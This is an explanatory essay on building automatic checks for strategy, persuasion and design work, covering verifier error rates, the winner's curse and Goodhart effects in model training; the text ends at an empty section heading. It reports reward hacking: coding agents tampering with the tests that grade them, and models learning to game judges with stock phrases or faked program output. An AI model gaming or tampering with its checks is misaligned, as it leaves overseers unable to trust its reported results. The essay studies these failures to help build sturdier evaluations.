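# Building automatic checks for strategy, persuasion and design quality: five kinds of verifier, from exact tests to real-world outcomes

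## What a check does and how the five kinds compare

A verifier, or check, is any procedure that gives a verdict or score on a piece of work. Examples include a spelling checker, a school examiner, a competition jury and the sales figures for a new product. Anyone with more candidate work than time to read it needs verifiers. AI developers especially need them because they use automatic verdicts to select among a language model's answers and to train the model to give better ones.

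Programming has unusually good verifiers. After changing a line of code, a programmer can run the compiler, which rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, and then a set of tests, which run the program on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Both take seconds and cost almost nothing. A strategist who has written a memo advising a company to enter a new market has neither tool. Colleagues can read the memo and disagree about it. If the company enters the market, the results will take years to appear and will also depend on exchange rates, competitors and luck. Persuasive letters and page designs are similarly hard to check. A program can count the words in a letter or measure the contrast between text and background on a page, but there is no equivalent of a compiler for checking whether the letter persuades.

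So anyone who wants to select, improve or train on such work has to build a check for it, and that check will nearly always score a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what someone wants. Passing tests stand in for working software, and a reader's approval stands in for a sound strategy. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), from the group that builds Alibaba's Qwen language models, makes the general point that every verifier approximates a human intention, and that the person who holds the intention often cannot state it in full until a counterexample shows what they left out.

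A rough proxy can serve well for years if nobody is trying to score highly on it. It becomes less reliable as optimisation pressure increases, meaning how hard the generator (the person or model producing the work) is selected or trained to raise the score. Training a model on millions of scored attempts applies far more pressure than picking the better of two drafts. If a manager scores memos by the number of risks they list, the lists will grow longer, whether or not the thinking improves. Raising the score without the improvement it was meant to track is called reward hacking, or gaming.

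Much of the current interest in verifiers comes from one training method. In reinforcement learning a model makes many attempts at a task, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that highly rewarded attempts become more likely. When the reward comes from an automatic check, researchers speak of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as its usual domains. In the guide's formulation, training amounts to maximising

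E[verify(y, y\*)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where y is the model's answer, y\* the reference answer and verify the check. The first term is therefore the average verdict over many questions and attempts. The second is a penalty for drift. KL measures how far the trained model's answers have moved, as a distribution, from those of a reference model, and β sets the price of moving. The guide counts it as RLVR's main advantage that a fixed program replaces a learned scoring model, which leaves only one way to fail: an answer that passes the check without being correct. That is a wide exception. It takes in every case where the proxy and the goal come apart.

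A training loop of this kind needs verdicts that are quick to produce, because each one provides little information. The philosopher Toby Ord calculates how little in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In ordinary pre-training, where a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), each token can supply up to 16 bits of information early on and perhaps 3 bits later. A pass-or-fail verdict supplies at most one bit, and it arrives only at the end of an attempt that may run to 10,000 tokens, or to about a million on long tasks. The maximum is one bit only when the model succeeds half the time, and it falls to about 0.47 bits at a 10% success rate. Ord describes these figures as upper limits, and partial credit could raise them, but training still takes a very large number of attempts, each with its own verdict. For 100,000 attempts, a single machine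 taking one second per verdict would finish in 28 hours, while an expert reading for one hour per verdict would need fifty working years.

### What makes a task easy to check

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei listed five properties that make a task suitable for this kind of training: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely tracks the solution's quality, and the check can rank solutions to the same problem rather than only pass or fail them. According to Wei, most of the popular benchmarks of the past decade have the first four properties, and averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples makes up for the lack of the fifth.

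The market-entry memo lacks most of these properties. Competent people disagree about what a good strategy looks like, and the results take years to appear and are noisy. Only the last property seems achievable, since experienced readers can often say which of two memos is better even when they could not justify a score out of ten for either.

These properties can change, and Wei points out that preparation can make a task much easier to check. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition mathematics problem that would be hard to mark from scratch. Once someone has written tests with good coverage, they can check any number of code solutions, which avoids the tedious work of reading each one for errors. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. For the request "name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players settles the common answers, but the obscure ones still have to be looked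 up. Most of the work of building a verifier for strategy or design is preparation. Someone puts a lot of effort into a rubric (a written list of weighted requirements), a simulation or a set of marked examples once, so that each later verdict takes less effort.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave a shorter list in November 2025, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted. For a model to practise a task, the environment has to be resettable, so that a new attempt can begin; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one. The last two conditions overlap with Wei's list, but resettability does not. It may be the hardest condition to meet for strategy, because a company that has entered Brazil cannot return to the moment of the decision and try Mexico instead.

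Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) proposed an older scheme, from outside machine learning, in *Three Levels of Rationality Verification*. He wanted to know how to tell whether training in clear thinking works, and sorted methods of verification by what they are good enough for. Reputational verification is good enough to keep teachers honest. For example, a martial arts teacher who sometimes fights realistic duels against other schools, and does not lose too often, is at least not a fraud. Experimental verification lets a researcher compare a hundred applications of one method with a hundred of another and run statistics on the difference. Organisational verification has to be good enough for deciding whether to hire, promote or admit individual people, so it must work even when they try to game it. Asking people to rate their happiness from one to ten works tolerably in an experiment, but it would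 stop working if a hedge fund used the ratings to hire, because applicants could give whatever rating would get them the job.

Two points in Yudkowsky's essay apply to memos and letters. The first is that a noisy measure can still work in an experiment, because random assignment of enough subjects averages out the noise, but judging one individual requires a measure with little noise. So donations across a thousand letters can show that one way of writing appeals beats another, but they provide very little evidence about whether any one letter is good. The second is that a difficult and expensive measurement can become the gold standard for validating cheaper ones. A team that can measure real outcomes for only fifty designs can use those results to learn how far to trust a cheaper score on the next five thousand.

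### The ladder of five rungs

The available checks can be sorted into five kinds, ordered from mechanical tests to real-world outcomes. This classification draws on work in software testing, language-model training, human evaluation and field experiments, but no single paper presents it in this form. The costs below are rough order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Rung | Example | Cost and delay of a verdict | What it covers | How a generator games it |
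|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check: a mechanical test of a fully defined property | The memo's budget lines add up to its total; the page's text contrast exceeds a set ratio | Almost nothing; under a second | One narrow property, completely | Meeting the letter of the rule and neglecting everything else |
| Executable specification: a standard written as a program, test suite or simulation | A script fills in and submits the page's order form; a financial model reruns the memo's forecast under worse assumptions | High to build, then cents; seconds to minutes | Whatever behaviour its author thought to write down | Fitting the visible tests, tampering with them, exploiting errors in the simulation |
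| Model judge: a language model that grades or compares work | A model marks a memo against a twelve-point rubric | Cents to dollars; seconds to minutes | Broad qualities such as clarity, relevance and coherence | Length, confident tone, phrases that the judge happens to favour |
| Human review | Three experienced strategists read the memo and score it separately | Tens to thousands of dollars; hours to weeks | Much of the intention, including things nobody wrote down | Polish, flattery, hiding weak points where a busy reader will not look |
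| Real-world outcome | Donations after a mailing; market share three years after entry | Often very high; days to years | The goal itself, or something near it, mixed with luck | Chasing the measured period or number at the expense of what follows |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the verdicts become less certain, and the checks test something closer to what people want. A program can determine with certainty that a charity's appeal letter has fewer than 300 words, though hardly anyone cares about that for its own sake. The charity does care about donations, but if this year's letter raised more than last year's, the reason may be that it went to richer people. The donation total is as exact as the word count, but inferring the letter's quality from it is uncertain.

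Because the ladder mixes these two orderings, a higher rung is not simply better or worse than a lower one. The orderings do not always conflict. In chess, the exact check is whether the king is in checkmate, which is also the goal. An engineer may be right to trust a load simulation of a bridge over a senior colleague's opinion of it. For strategy, persuasion and design, however, the orderings do conflict, which is why it helps to use several rungs together.

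The Qwen Team grades verification signals on three properties that help describe what each kind of verifier lacks. These are scalability (whether the signal is cheap enough to produce in the volume that training needs), faithfulness (how much of the real intention it reflects) and robustness (whether it stays faithful on varied and hostile inputs, and as the generator improves). The team argues that most existing methods achieve only two of the three. Unit tests, which each check one small piece of a program's behaviour, scale and are relatively robust, but they capture only a small part of the intention. Model judges scale and are faithful, but a stronger generator learns to exploit them. Expert review is faithful and robust, but there are too few experts for it to scale.

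This classification comes from experience, and nobody has shown that the third property must always be missing. Some entries are also open to dispute. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) uses nearly the same requirements (a verifier should be sound, cheap and robust under optimisation) but holds that only formally grounded domains meet them today: proof checkers, program execution and the rules of games. It groups human raters with model judges as substitutes that fail under enough optimisation pressure. The two accounts probably have different reviewers in mind. A specialist who reads ten memos a month, and whose marks feed no training run, is much harder to game than a crowd of hurried raters whose preferences train a model for months. A check's robustness therefore depends on the pressure it faces as well as on what kind of check it is. The Qwen Team describes coding agents that tampered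 with the tests themselves, so program execution isn't automatically safe either.

Most exact checks on unfinished human work, such as a strategy, are one-sided. They test necessary conditions, so they can reliably reject some bad work but cannot certify good work. For example, checking that a budget's lines add up will catch arithmetic errors but won't show whether the budget is sensible. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies how to train on such checks. For constraints that are hard to define formally, the paper has a language model search a solution for errors instead of asking it whether the solution is correct, because certifying correctness is a stronger claim than finding one specific mistake. The model can still report errors that are not there, so the paper also measures how one-sided the check is in practice. A memo writer can collect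 dozens of one-sided checks with little effort, but passing them all shows only that the memo is free of those particular faults.

Disagreement also limits a check's accuracy, however well the check is built. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that no deterministic verifier can be perfectly accurate on a task where people disagree about the right answer. For example, if 70% of qualified readers prefer the first of two page designs and 30% prefer the second, a check that always returns the same winner contradicts at least 30% of them. The check's designer can instead build one that predicts how opinion will divide.

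### Whether checking is easier than producing

Building automatic checks seems to rest on the idea that checking work is easier than doing it, which is often but not always true. Wei's examples include sudoku, where finding a solution means trying many candidates but confirming one is quick. Wei also gives cases where the two are about equally hard, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, and cases where checking is harder. Verifying every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes one sentence, but learning whether it does people good would take years.

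Checking is hard when a claim covers all cases, and harder still when someone has a reason to hide the case that fails. Wei gives the example of a site like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to code but which, he says, any layperson can quickly tell is working. A layperson can confirm in one visit that the photographs load, but not that the site keeps passwords safe or can handle ten times the traffic. Those claims concern every possible visit, including visits by people trying to break in.

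The Qwen Team thinks that for coding agents (models that carry out programming tasks on their own), producing a complex candidate solution is now easier than verifying it reliably, whereas the reverse used to be true. The team cites Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The theorem supports the team's view less than it may seem to, because a client does not have to accept every program. The client can ask for one that is easy to check and send back anything else.

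That reply also applies fairly well to memos. A reader cannot easily verify forty pages of confident prose, but can require numbered assumptions, a source for each figure and a spreadsheet that reproduces the forecast. The reader can also use a critic, because a specific objection ("the market estimate counts the same customers twice") is usually much easier to confirm than to find. Neither method shows that every flaw has been found.

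### Verifier's law and its critics

Wei concluded that the ease of training an AI on a task "is proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both "possible to solve" and easy to check. Wei calls this conclusion verifier's law.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* notes that with a perfect check, the chance of finding a correct answer in k attempts grows as 1 − e^(−pk), where p is the chance that any one attempt succeeds. A model that is right once in a hundred tries has about a 99% chance of being right at least once in 500, and the check identifies the correct answer. Training on correct answers found this way then raises p.

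Mathematics is the best evidence for the law. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes that AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in the field, in 88 hours. His observation about where progress has occurred within mathematics supports the law even more strongly than that result. Progress has leaned towards the parts where verification is easiest, such as finding counterexamples, and away from inventing new theories.

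Wei's own evidence is weaker. Wei observes that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that most have been solved so far, but also says that hard-to-verify benchmarks would struggle to become popular. A sample made up almost entirely of easily checked tasks cannot show that such tasks get solved sooner than others. The word "proportional" is also too strong, since nobody has measured verifiability and ease of training on scales that would allow the comparison. The second part of the law covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", and a task can be easy to verify without meeting that condition in practice. Multiplying two primes confirms a proposed factorisation at once, but this does not make it feasible to find the factors of a large enough number. If a task stays unsolved, a defender of the law can always say that it was not possible to solve.

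Computer use, in which a model operates ordinary websites and applications, is a more instructive difficulty. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel asked why it had progressed so much more slowly than coding when its results are just as easy to verify, for example by checking whether an order went through. Patel suggests several causes, including a shortage of good training data and the large size of video, but emphasizes a requirement missing from Wei's list, that a task be "grindable". A thousand agents can work on the same programming problem in identical copies of the software, but they cannot practise the same purchase on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block the bots. Developers can build replicas of popular applications for practice, and Patel expects fast progress once models can write the replicas themselves.

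This is close to Karpathy's demand for a resettable environment, which Patel extends to building a business, winning a court case and helping a candidate win an election. All three have clear results, but they can't be replayed thousands of times with small variations, so nobody can isolate which action produced the result. For strategy, this is a bigger problem than vagueness about what counts as success, because even a company with a perfectly defined goal gets only one noisy result per strategy.

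The narrow reading of the law is therefore a fair rule of thumb, provided we add that AI learns easily checked tasks quickly only if attempts are also easy to repeat. Many people draw the stronger conclusion that AI will stay poor at whatever is hard to check. That conclusion depends on two questions, which the policy researcher Helen Toner separated in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*. The first is where, beyond mathematics and code, a computer can grade answers to hard problems. The second is how much gains in the graded areas improve AI's performance in the rest.

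Ord thinks reinforcement learning greatly improves models in the areas developers choose but adds little elsewhere, whereas pre-training on human text taught them thousands of subjects that nobody had singled out. As a precedent, Ord cites DeepMind's earlier game-playing systems. Training on one Atari game usually impeded learning another, and a program with superhuman strength at Go could not play tic-tac-toe against a child. Ord presents the claim as a hypothesis, and the precedent is imperfect because those systems started with no general knowledge, while today's language models start with a great deal. In June, Patel likewise called it an open empirical question whether RLVR would generalise to work such as politics or company-building.

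The case for optimism has more recent data. *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (Benjamin Todd, December 2026) collects results from fields that people usually call unverifiable. One benchmark compares the scores that models and experts give to over a thousand conceptual arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. On a set of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Todd also reports that about a fifth of books are now more than 25% AI-generated and that they take about 10% of revenue. He concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other skills, but argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on such tasks but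 take longer.

These figures are strong evidence against the view that progress is limited to tasks with exact checks. They are weaker evidence about work that has no check at all, because each comes from a check of some kind. Experts scored the philosophical arguments, and buyers chose the books. The philosophy benchmark tests whether a model can evaluate an argument as an expert would, which is the skill a judge needs. Its results are therefore encouraging for anyone building a model judge, but they are only indirect evidence about whether models can write original arguments. Book sales measure what people will pay for, which a publisher may count as the goal but a critic would not.

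A task can also look uncheckable because the models attempting it are too weak. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026) gave 12 models released over three years the same task, reproducing a piece of research. The oldest models came nowhere near a correct result, so there was nothing to check, and anyone judging by them would have called the task unverifiable. Finer measurement would have shown steady partial progress years before any model produced something useful. A team that gives up on a check for strategy memos because every draft fails it may need a check that measures partial progress.

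Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, addresses the objection most relevant to anyone building a verifier, which Cindy Wu raised in reply to Patel's November essay. Wu argues that somebody has to define a metric before a model can be improved against it, and that most of the work is turning a fuzzy concept into a metric the model can improve on without gaming it. Patel answers that AI research already has solid metrics, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen. That may be a sufficient answer for AI research, but Wu's description of the work is accurate for strategy, persuasion and design, which have no such ready-made metric.

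## Measuring a check before relying on it

To measure how often a check for strategy memos is wrong, a team needs a more trusted verdict on the same memos, usually from careful human reviewers. Suppose for simplicity that the reviewers call each memo good or bad, and that the check accepts or rejects it. The check is wrong when it accepts a bad memo (a false positive) or rejects a good one (a false negative). The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad memos that the check accepts, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of good memos that it rejects.

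Youden's index, which comes from the evaluation of medical tests, combines the two:

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

A perfect check has a J of 1. A check that accepts good and bad work equally often, as a coin toss would, has a J of 0. J is negative if the check accepts bad work more often than good.

### Why J matters for training

If a model receives a reward of 1 for each accepted attempt and 0 for each rejected one, a good attempt receives 1 − FNR on average and a bad attempt receives FPR. The difference is J. The usual training methods compare each attempt's reward with the average reward for a group of attempts at the same task. If a share p of the attempts is bad, that average is (1 − FNR) − J·p. A good attempt therefore beats the average by J·p, and a bad one falls short of it by J·(1 − p). With a perfect check, these figures would be p and 1 − p, so the check's errors multiply the learning signal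 by J.

This derivation assumes that errors are random, meaning that every bad attempt has the same chance of acceptance and every good attempt the same chance of rejection. On that assumption Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived an equation for how the share of bad attempts changes during training:

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. GRPO, a common training algorithm, divides the signal by σ. Only J determines the direction of change. If J is positive, the bad share p shrinks towards zero. If J is zero, the model drifts, and if J is negative, it gets steadily worse. The equation also shows that a model that never produces a good attempt (p = 1) learns nothing, even from a perfect check.

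Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small model to write Python programs while deliberately corrupting its rewards. As predicted, performance improved when J was positive and declined when it was negative. They summarise the result for positive J as "rate, not fate", because noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. This applies to unlimited training; on a fixed budget, slower learning produces a worse model. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of such experiments by Gupta and Joshi (2026), lists the scores these runs reached: 20.8 with clean rewards, but at a J of 0.3, 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

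### Why J is not enough for selection

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are good. The check has an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 7%, so J is 0.83. It accepts 93 of the good drafts and 90 of the 900 bad ones, so just over half of the drafts it accepts are good. It classifies 903 of the 1,000 drafts correctly, but a check that rejected every draft would classify 900 correctly.

If optimisation raises the FPR to 30%, the check accepts 270 bad drafts and the same 93 good ones, so only about a quarter of what it accepts is good. J falls only to 0.63, which is still quite good for training under random-error theory. Someone who plans to send out every accepted memo needs to know the share of accepted work that is good, rather than J, and that share depends on the generator as well as the check. If half of the original 1,000 drafts had been good, the first check would have accepted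 465 good drafts and 50 bad ones, and 90% of its acceptances would have been correct.

The FPR can rise even if the check stays the same, because a generator under pressure to pass produces more of the bad work that the check accepts. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepted (its FPR) rose from 32% to 83% as the models producing the answers became stronger. That verifier worked without an answer key, as a check on a strategy memo must.

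### Picking the best of a hundred drafts

Many checks give a score instead of a pass or fail, and people often use them to pick the highest-scoring of many drafts. Even if a check's errors average out to zero across all drafts, the winning draft's score is usually too high, because picking the highest score favors drafts that were scored too generously.

Suppose the true quality of 100 drafts follows a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each draft's score is its quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives 5.015 as the expected distance between the highest and lowest of 100 standard normal values, so by symmetry the highest is expected to be about 2.5. A perfect check would therefore pick a draft with an expected quality of 2.5. The noisy scores have a variance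 of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so the highest score is expected to be about 3.5. Because quality and error vary equally, each accounts for half of a high score on average, and the top-scoring draft has an expected quality of about 1.8.

Selection still helped a great deal, since a random draft would have an expected quality of 0. But a perfect check could have found an equally good draft among only 16, and the winning score is, on average, higher than the draft's true quality. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the expected overestimate as √(V(1 − λ)) · m, where V is the variance of the error, λ is the share of the scores' variance that reflects true quality, and m is the expected highest of N standard normal values. Here V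 is 1, λ is a half and m is 2.5, which again gives 1.8.

The same thing happens when a team repeatedly revises one memo and keeps each revision that raises the score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyzes a case in which a revision makes the work one point worse and the measurement error has a standard deviation of one point. Such a revision still raises the score about 16% of the time. When it does, the measured change overstates the true one by 1.53 points on average, so the team records a gain of about half a point from a revision that made the work one point worse.

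### When errors have heavy tails

The calculation above assumes normally distributed errors, which become rare very quickly as they get larger. An error of more than five standard deviations in the favourable direction occurs about once in 3.5 million draws. Other kinds of error have heavy tails, meaning that very large values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose a check ranks market-entry memos by the return that their spreadsheets forecast. Most forecasts are off by a few per cent, but one in 200 confuses thousands with millions and shows an absurdly high return. With ten memos, there is a 5% chance that the top one ranks first because of that mistake. With 100 memos the chance is 39%, and with 1,000 it is above 99%.

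Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out how the top-scoring draft's quality changes as the number of drafts grows, assuming that quality has an upper limit and that the check's errors do not depend on quality. With normal errors, quality keeps improving towards the limit. With Laplace errors, whose tails are somewhat heavier, it levels off below the limit. With truly heavy-tailed errors, it eventually falls back to that of a draft picked at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes a worse case, in which the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the distribution of quality, and higher scores among the top scores go with lower quality.

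Normal errors can be harmful too, if they are larger for bad work than for good. Suppose a check always scores a sensible memo near its true value, but scores nonsense sometimes far too low and sometimes far too high. With enough drafts, some nonsense will get a very high score, and Gui and colleagues show that the top-scoring draft can then be worse than one picked at random. In one of their simulations where more drafts eventually made the result worse, the check's rank accuracy was still 0.83.

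It is less clear how common such errors are in practice. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved similar theorems and examined two reward models (models trained to predict which answers people prefer). The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests but does not prove that the errors were too. Gui and colleagues examined real pools of 32 answers per question and rarely found that quality declined with more selection; the only declines were in code generation. Pools that small cannot show what happens with thousands of drafts, because picking the best of N mostly tests the top 1/N of the scores. A defect that affects one draft in a thousand hardly matters until someone generates about a thousand drafts. Kwa and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of texts, but they measured only the scores and not the true quality.

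### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

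In the regressional kind, selecting for an inexact measure also selects for its errors, as in the best-of-100 calculation. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable, but a more precise check reduces the loss.

In the extremal kind, selection favors work so extreme that the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. For example, some wind gauges read too low once the wind exceeds the speed they were built for. Similarly, among ordinary strategy memos, those with more figures may well rest on more research. A memo with 300 figures is probably unreadable, but nobody would have learned that from a sample of ordinary memos.

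The causal kind comes from changing the measure without affecting the goal. Changing pupils' grades, for example, does not teach them anything. Similarly, letters that mention the donor's last gift may raise more money because the charities that write them also keep good records and choose recipients well. Adding the same sentence to another charity's letters would then do little, even though the correlation was real.

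The adversarial kind involves someone else with different goals. In a well-known but possibly untrue story, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people began breeding them for the reward. A consultant paid for each memo that passes a check has a similar incentive to study the check instead of the market.

A study from 2022 turned Goodhart's law from a saying into a measured curve for language models. Human verdicts were too expensive to collect in the necessary numbers, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a reward model with six billion parameters play the part of the human judges. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it and then optimised GPT-3-era language models against the imitations. The score from the imitation kept rising, while the score from the original first rose and then fell. For best-of-n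 selection, the original's score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constants α and β depend on the imitation. The curve peaks at d = α/2β. Larger imitations and more training data produced better peaks, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons to learn from, the imitations did little better than chance.

The study is now mainly of historical interest. Its models were small by current standards, its "true" score came from another model, and its exact curve may not apply to today's systems. Gao and colleagues mainly blamed the extremal kind of Goodhart effect for the decline, and wrote that their models were too weak for the adversarial kind. That assumption is no longer safe, because Gupta and Joshi report several experiments in which models learned to tamper with the program grading them.

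### Random errors and reproducible ones

By 2026, some studies had found that an imperfect verifier was good enough for training, while others had found noisy rewards destructive. Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors in October 2026, argue that most of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies examined different kinds of error. Random errors mostly slow learning. Systematic errors depend on some property of the work, such as its format or a particular phrase, so a generator can learn to trigger them. Systematic false positives can make learning stall or collapse.

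Training can tolerate many random errors. In one experiment in the survey, a model improved from about 5% to 72% on a set of competition mathematics problems even though the rewards for 40% of the training questions had the wrong sign. With clean rewards it reached 76%. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a peak test reward of 0.892 when both error rates were 5%, and 0.843 with an FPR of 40% and an FNR of 50%. However, the peak was still 0.781 when both rates were 50%, where J is zero and the check provides no information about correctness. Part of each peak reward must therefore come from something other than the check, such as what the model could already do or the separate penalty for bad formatting. A peak is also the best of many noisy measurements, so the winner's curse tends to inflate it.

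In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues compared the kinds of error directly. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always solve correctly, and inserted one kind of error at a time into an otherwise correct checker. After training, each model made 16 attempts at each of 500 new sums. The table gives the percentage of correct attempts.

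| Error inserted into the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing a certain polite opening word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
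| Accepts any answer containing a certain word linked to computer code | 0.6 | 2.0 |

A checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered the smaller model's score by about three percentage points. A checker that accepted every answer containing one particular word destroyed the model's ability to do the task. Few answers contained that word at the start, so the second checker's initial false positive rate was very low, and anyone who had measured J before training would have preferred it.

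The last two rows differ because each rewarded word came with its own way of answering. The polite opening came with ordinary step-by-step working, so the models kept much of their skill and only stopped improving once nearly every answer earned a reward. The code-related word came with writing a pretend program and making up its output, and training reinforced that whole habit. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended mainly on how often the models initially showed the rewarded behaviour and whether it usually accompanied right or wrong answers. When the code-related word earned the false reward only half the time, the models no longer exploited it.

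Another checker in the experiment accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. It accepted fewer wrong answers at first than the two-sided version but did more damage, apparently because it pushed the model consistently towards overestimates or underestimates. The main pattern recurred in a 32-billion-parameter model. The researchers chose these errors by hand, on a simple arithmetic task, so the experiment shows what a reproducible false positive can do, but not how often real checks contain a catastrophic one.

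Some naturally occurring errors in checks are fairly harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied ordinary program tests that sometimes accept incorrect code, and found that the share of false positives did not grow during training. Close to half of the undeserved reward still went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks where inspecting the code and tests could have predicted the problem. An average error rate would not have shown this concentration. By contrast, Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained against another language model's verdicts until 94% of its outputs were a stock opening phrase that the judge accepted.

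### Which way a check tends to err

Rules that compare an answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting good work, and model judges by accepting bad work. On one set of mathematics problems in the survey, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. A language model checking the same problems rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50. Rules often reject correct answers because of notation, and one audit found that 38.5% of the answers a checker had rejected were correct.

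This pattern has exceptions. Program tests are mechanical but often accept faulty code, because nobody wrote a test for the fault. Tests written by language models often do the opposite and reject correct programs. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a check wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects depends more on what it examines and who built it than on whether it is a rule or a model. A rule that looks for a heading called "Risks" will reject a good memo that discusses risks under "What could go wrong". A model judge is more likely to err by accepting a memo that names five risks and analyses none of them.

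The evidence behind these findings is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Qwen models can behave oddly on older mathematics benchmarks. One gained 21.4 percentage points from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. It could also often complete the benchmark's questions when given only part of them, which suggests that it had seen them before. Some of the apparent tolerance of noise may therefore be specific to these models and benchmarks. The danger from reproducible false positives seems more likely to carry over to memos and letters, because it depends only on the generator finding something that the check rewards by mistake.

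### What to measure

Before relying on a check, a team should measure how often it accepts bad work and how often it rejects good work. The test should use the generator's own current outputs, because older or human-written samples may not contain the mistakes the generator now makes. Reviewers judge a sample without seeing the check's verdicts, and the team then calculates the error rate separately for the good and the bad pieces. Small samples leave these rates uncertain. If a check accepts 5 of 50 bad drafts, its true false positive rate could plausibly be from 4% to 21%, and even if it accepts none of the 50, the rate could still be about 6%. If the team will use only the highest-scoring drafts, reviewers should also judge a sample of those. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the error rates at both the start and the end of training. During a long run, it is wise to measure them in between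 as well.

Repeatability is easier to measure because it needs no trusted reviewer. The team runs the check several times on the same memo and sees how much the score varies. If it varies as much as true quality differs between memos, the check is at best as good as the one in the best-of-100 example. Averaging four independent readings would raise the winner's expected quality there from 1.8 to 2.2. But a perfectly repeatable check can still be wrong every time. Arbuzov distinguishes chance variation, which averaging removes, from biases that the judges share, which it does not. If twelve judges have biases correlated at 0.9, averaging their scores reduces bias about as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would, even though the average looks much steadier than any single score. In one study in the survey, nine leading model judges were worth about two independent votes.

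The cost per verdict should include every repeated reading and the time the generator spends waiting. At five cents a reading, 100,000 attempts with four readings each cost $20,000. A more accurate check is not always worth the extra money and time. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that was far more accurate than a standard rule-based one but improved the trained model by only 0.8 percentage points. Another verifier, which combined rules with a model, produced a gain of 2.3 points but lengthened training by about a quarter.

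Finally, the team should run an adversarial trial, in which a person or a model tries to raise the score without improving the work. The trial should include empty, irrelevant and superficially polished submissions, and trusted reviewers should judge whatever scores well. The team can also pick the highest-scoring of 10, 100 and 1,000 drafts and have the reviewers compare the winners. If the scores keep rising but the reviewers see no improvement, the team has learned roughly how many drafts it can choose among before a higher score stops meaning better work. A trial that finds no weakness is only mildly reassuring, because a model in training may search for longer and in different ways. Gupta and Joshi report that one scoring model withstood a deliberate attack but still failed when another model was trained against it.

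## Writing exact checks and executable specifications

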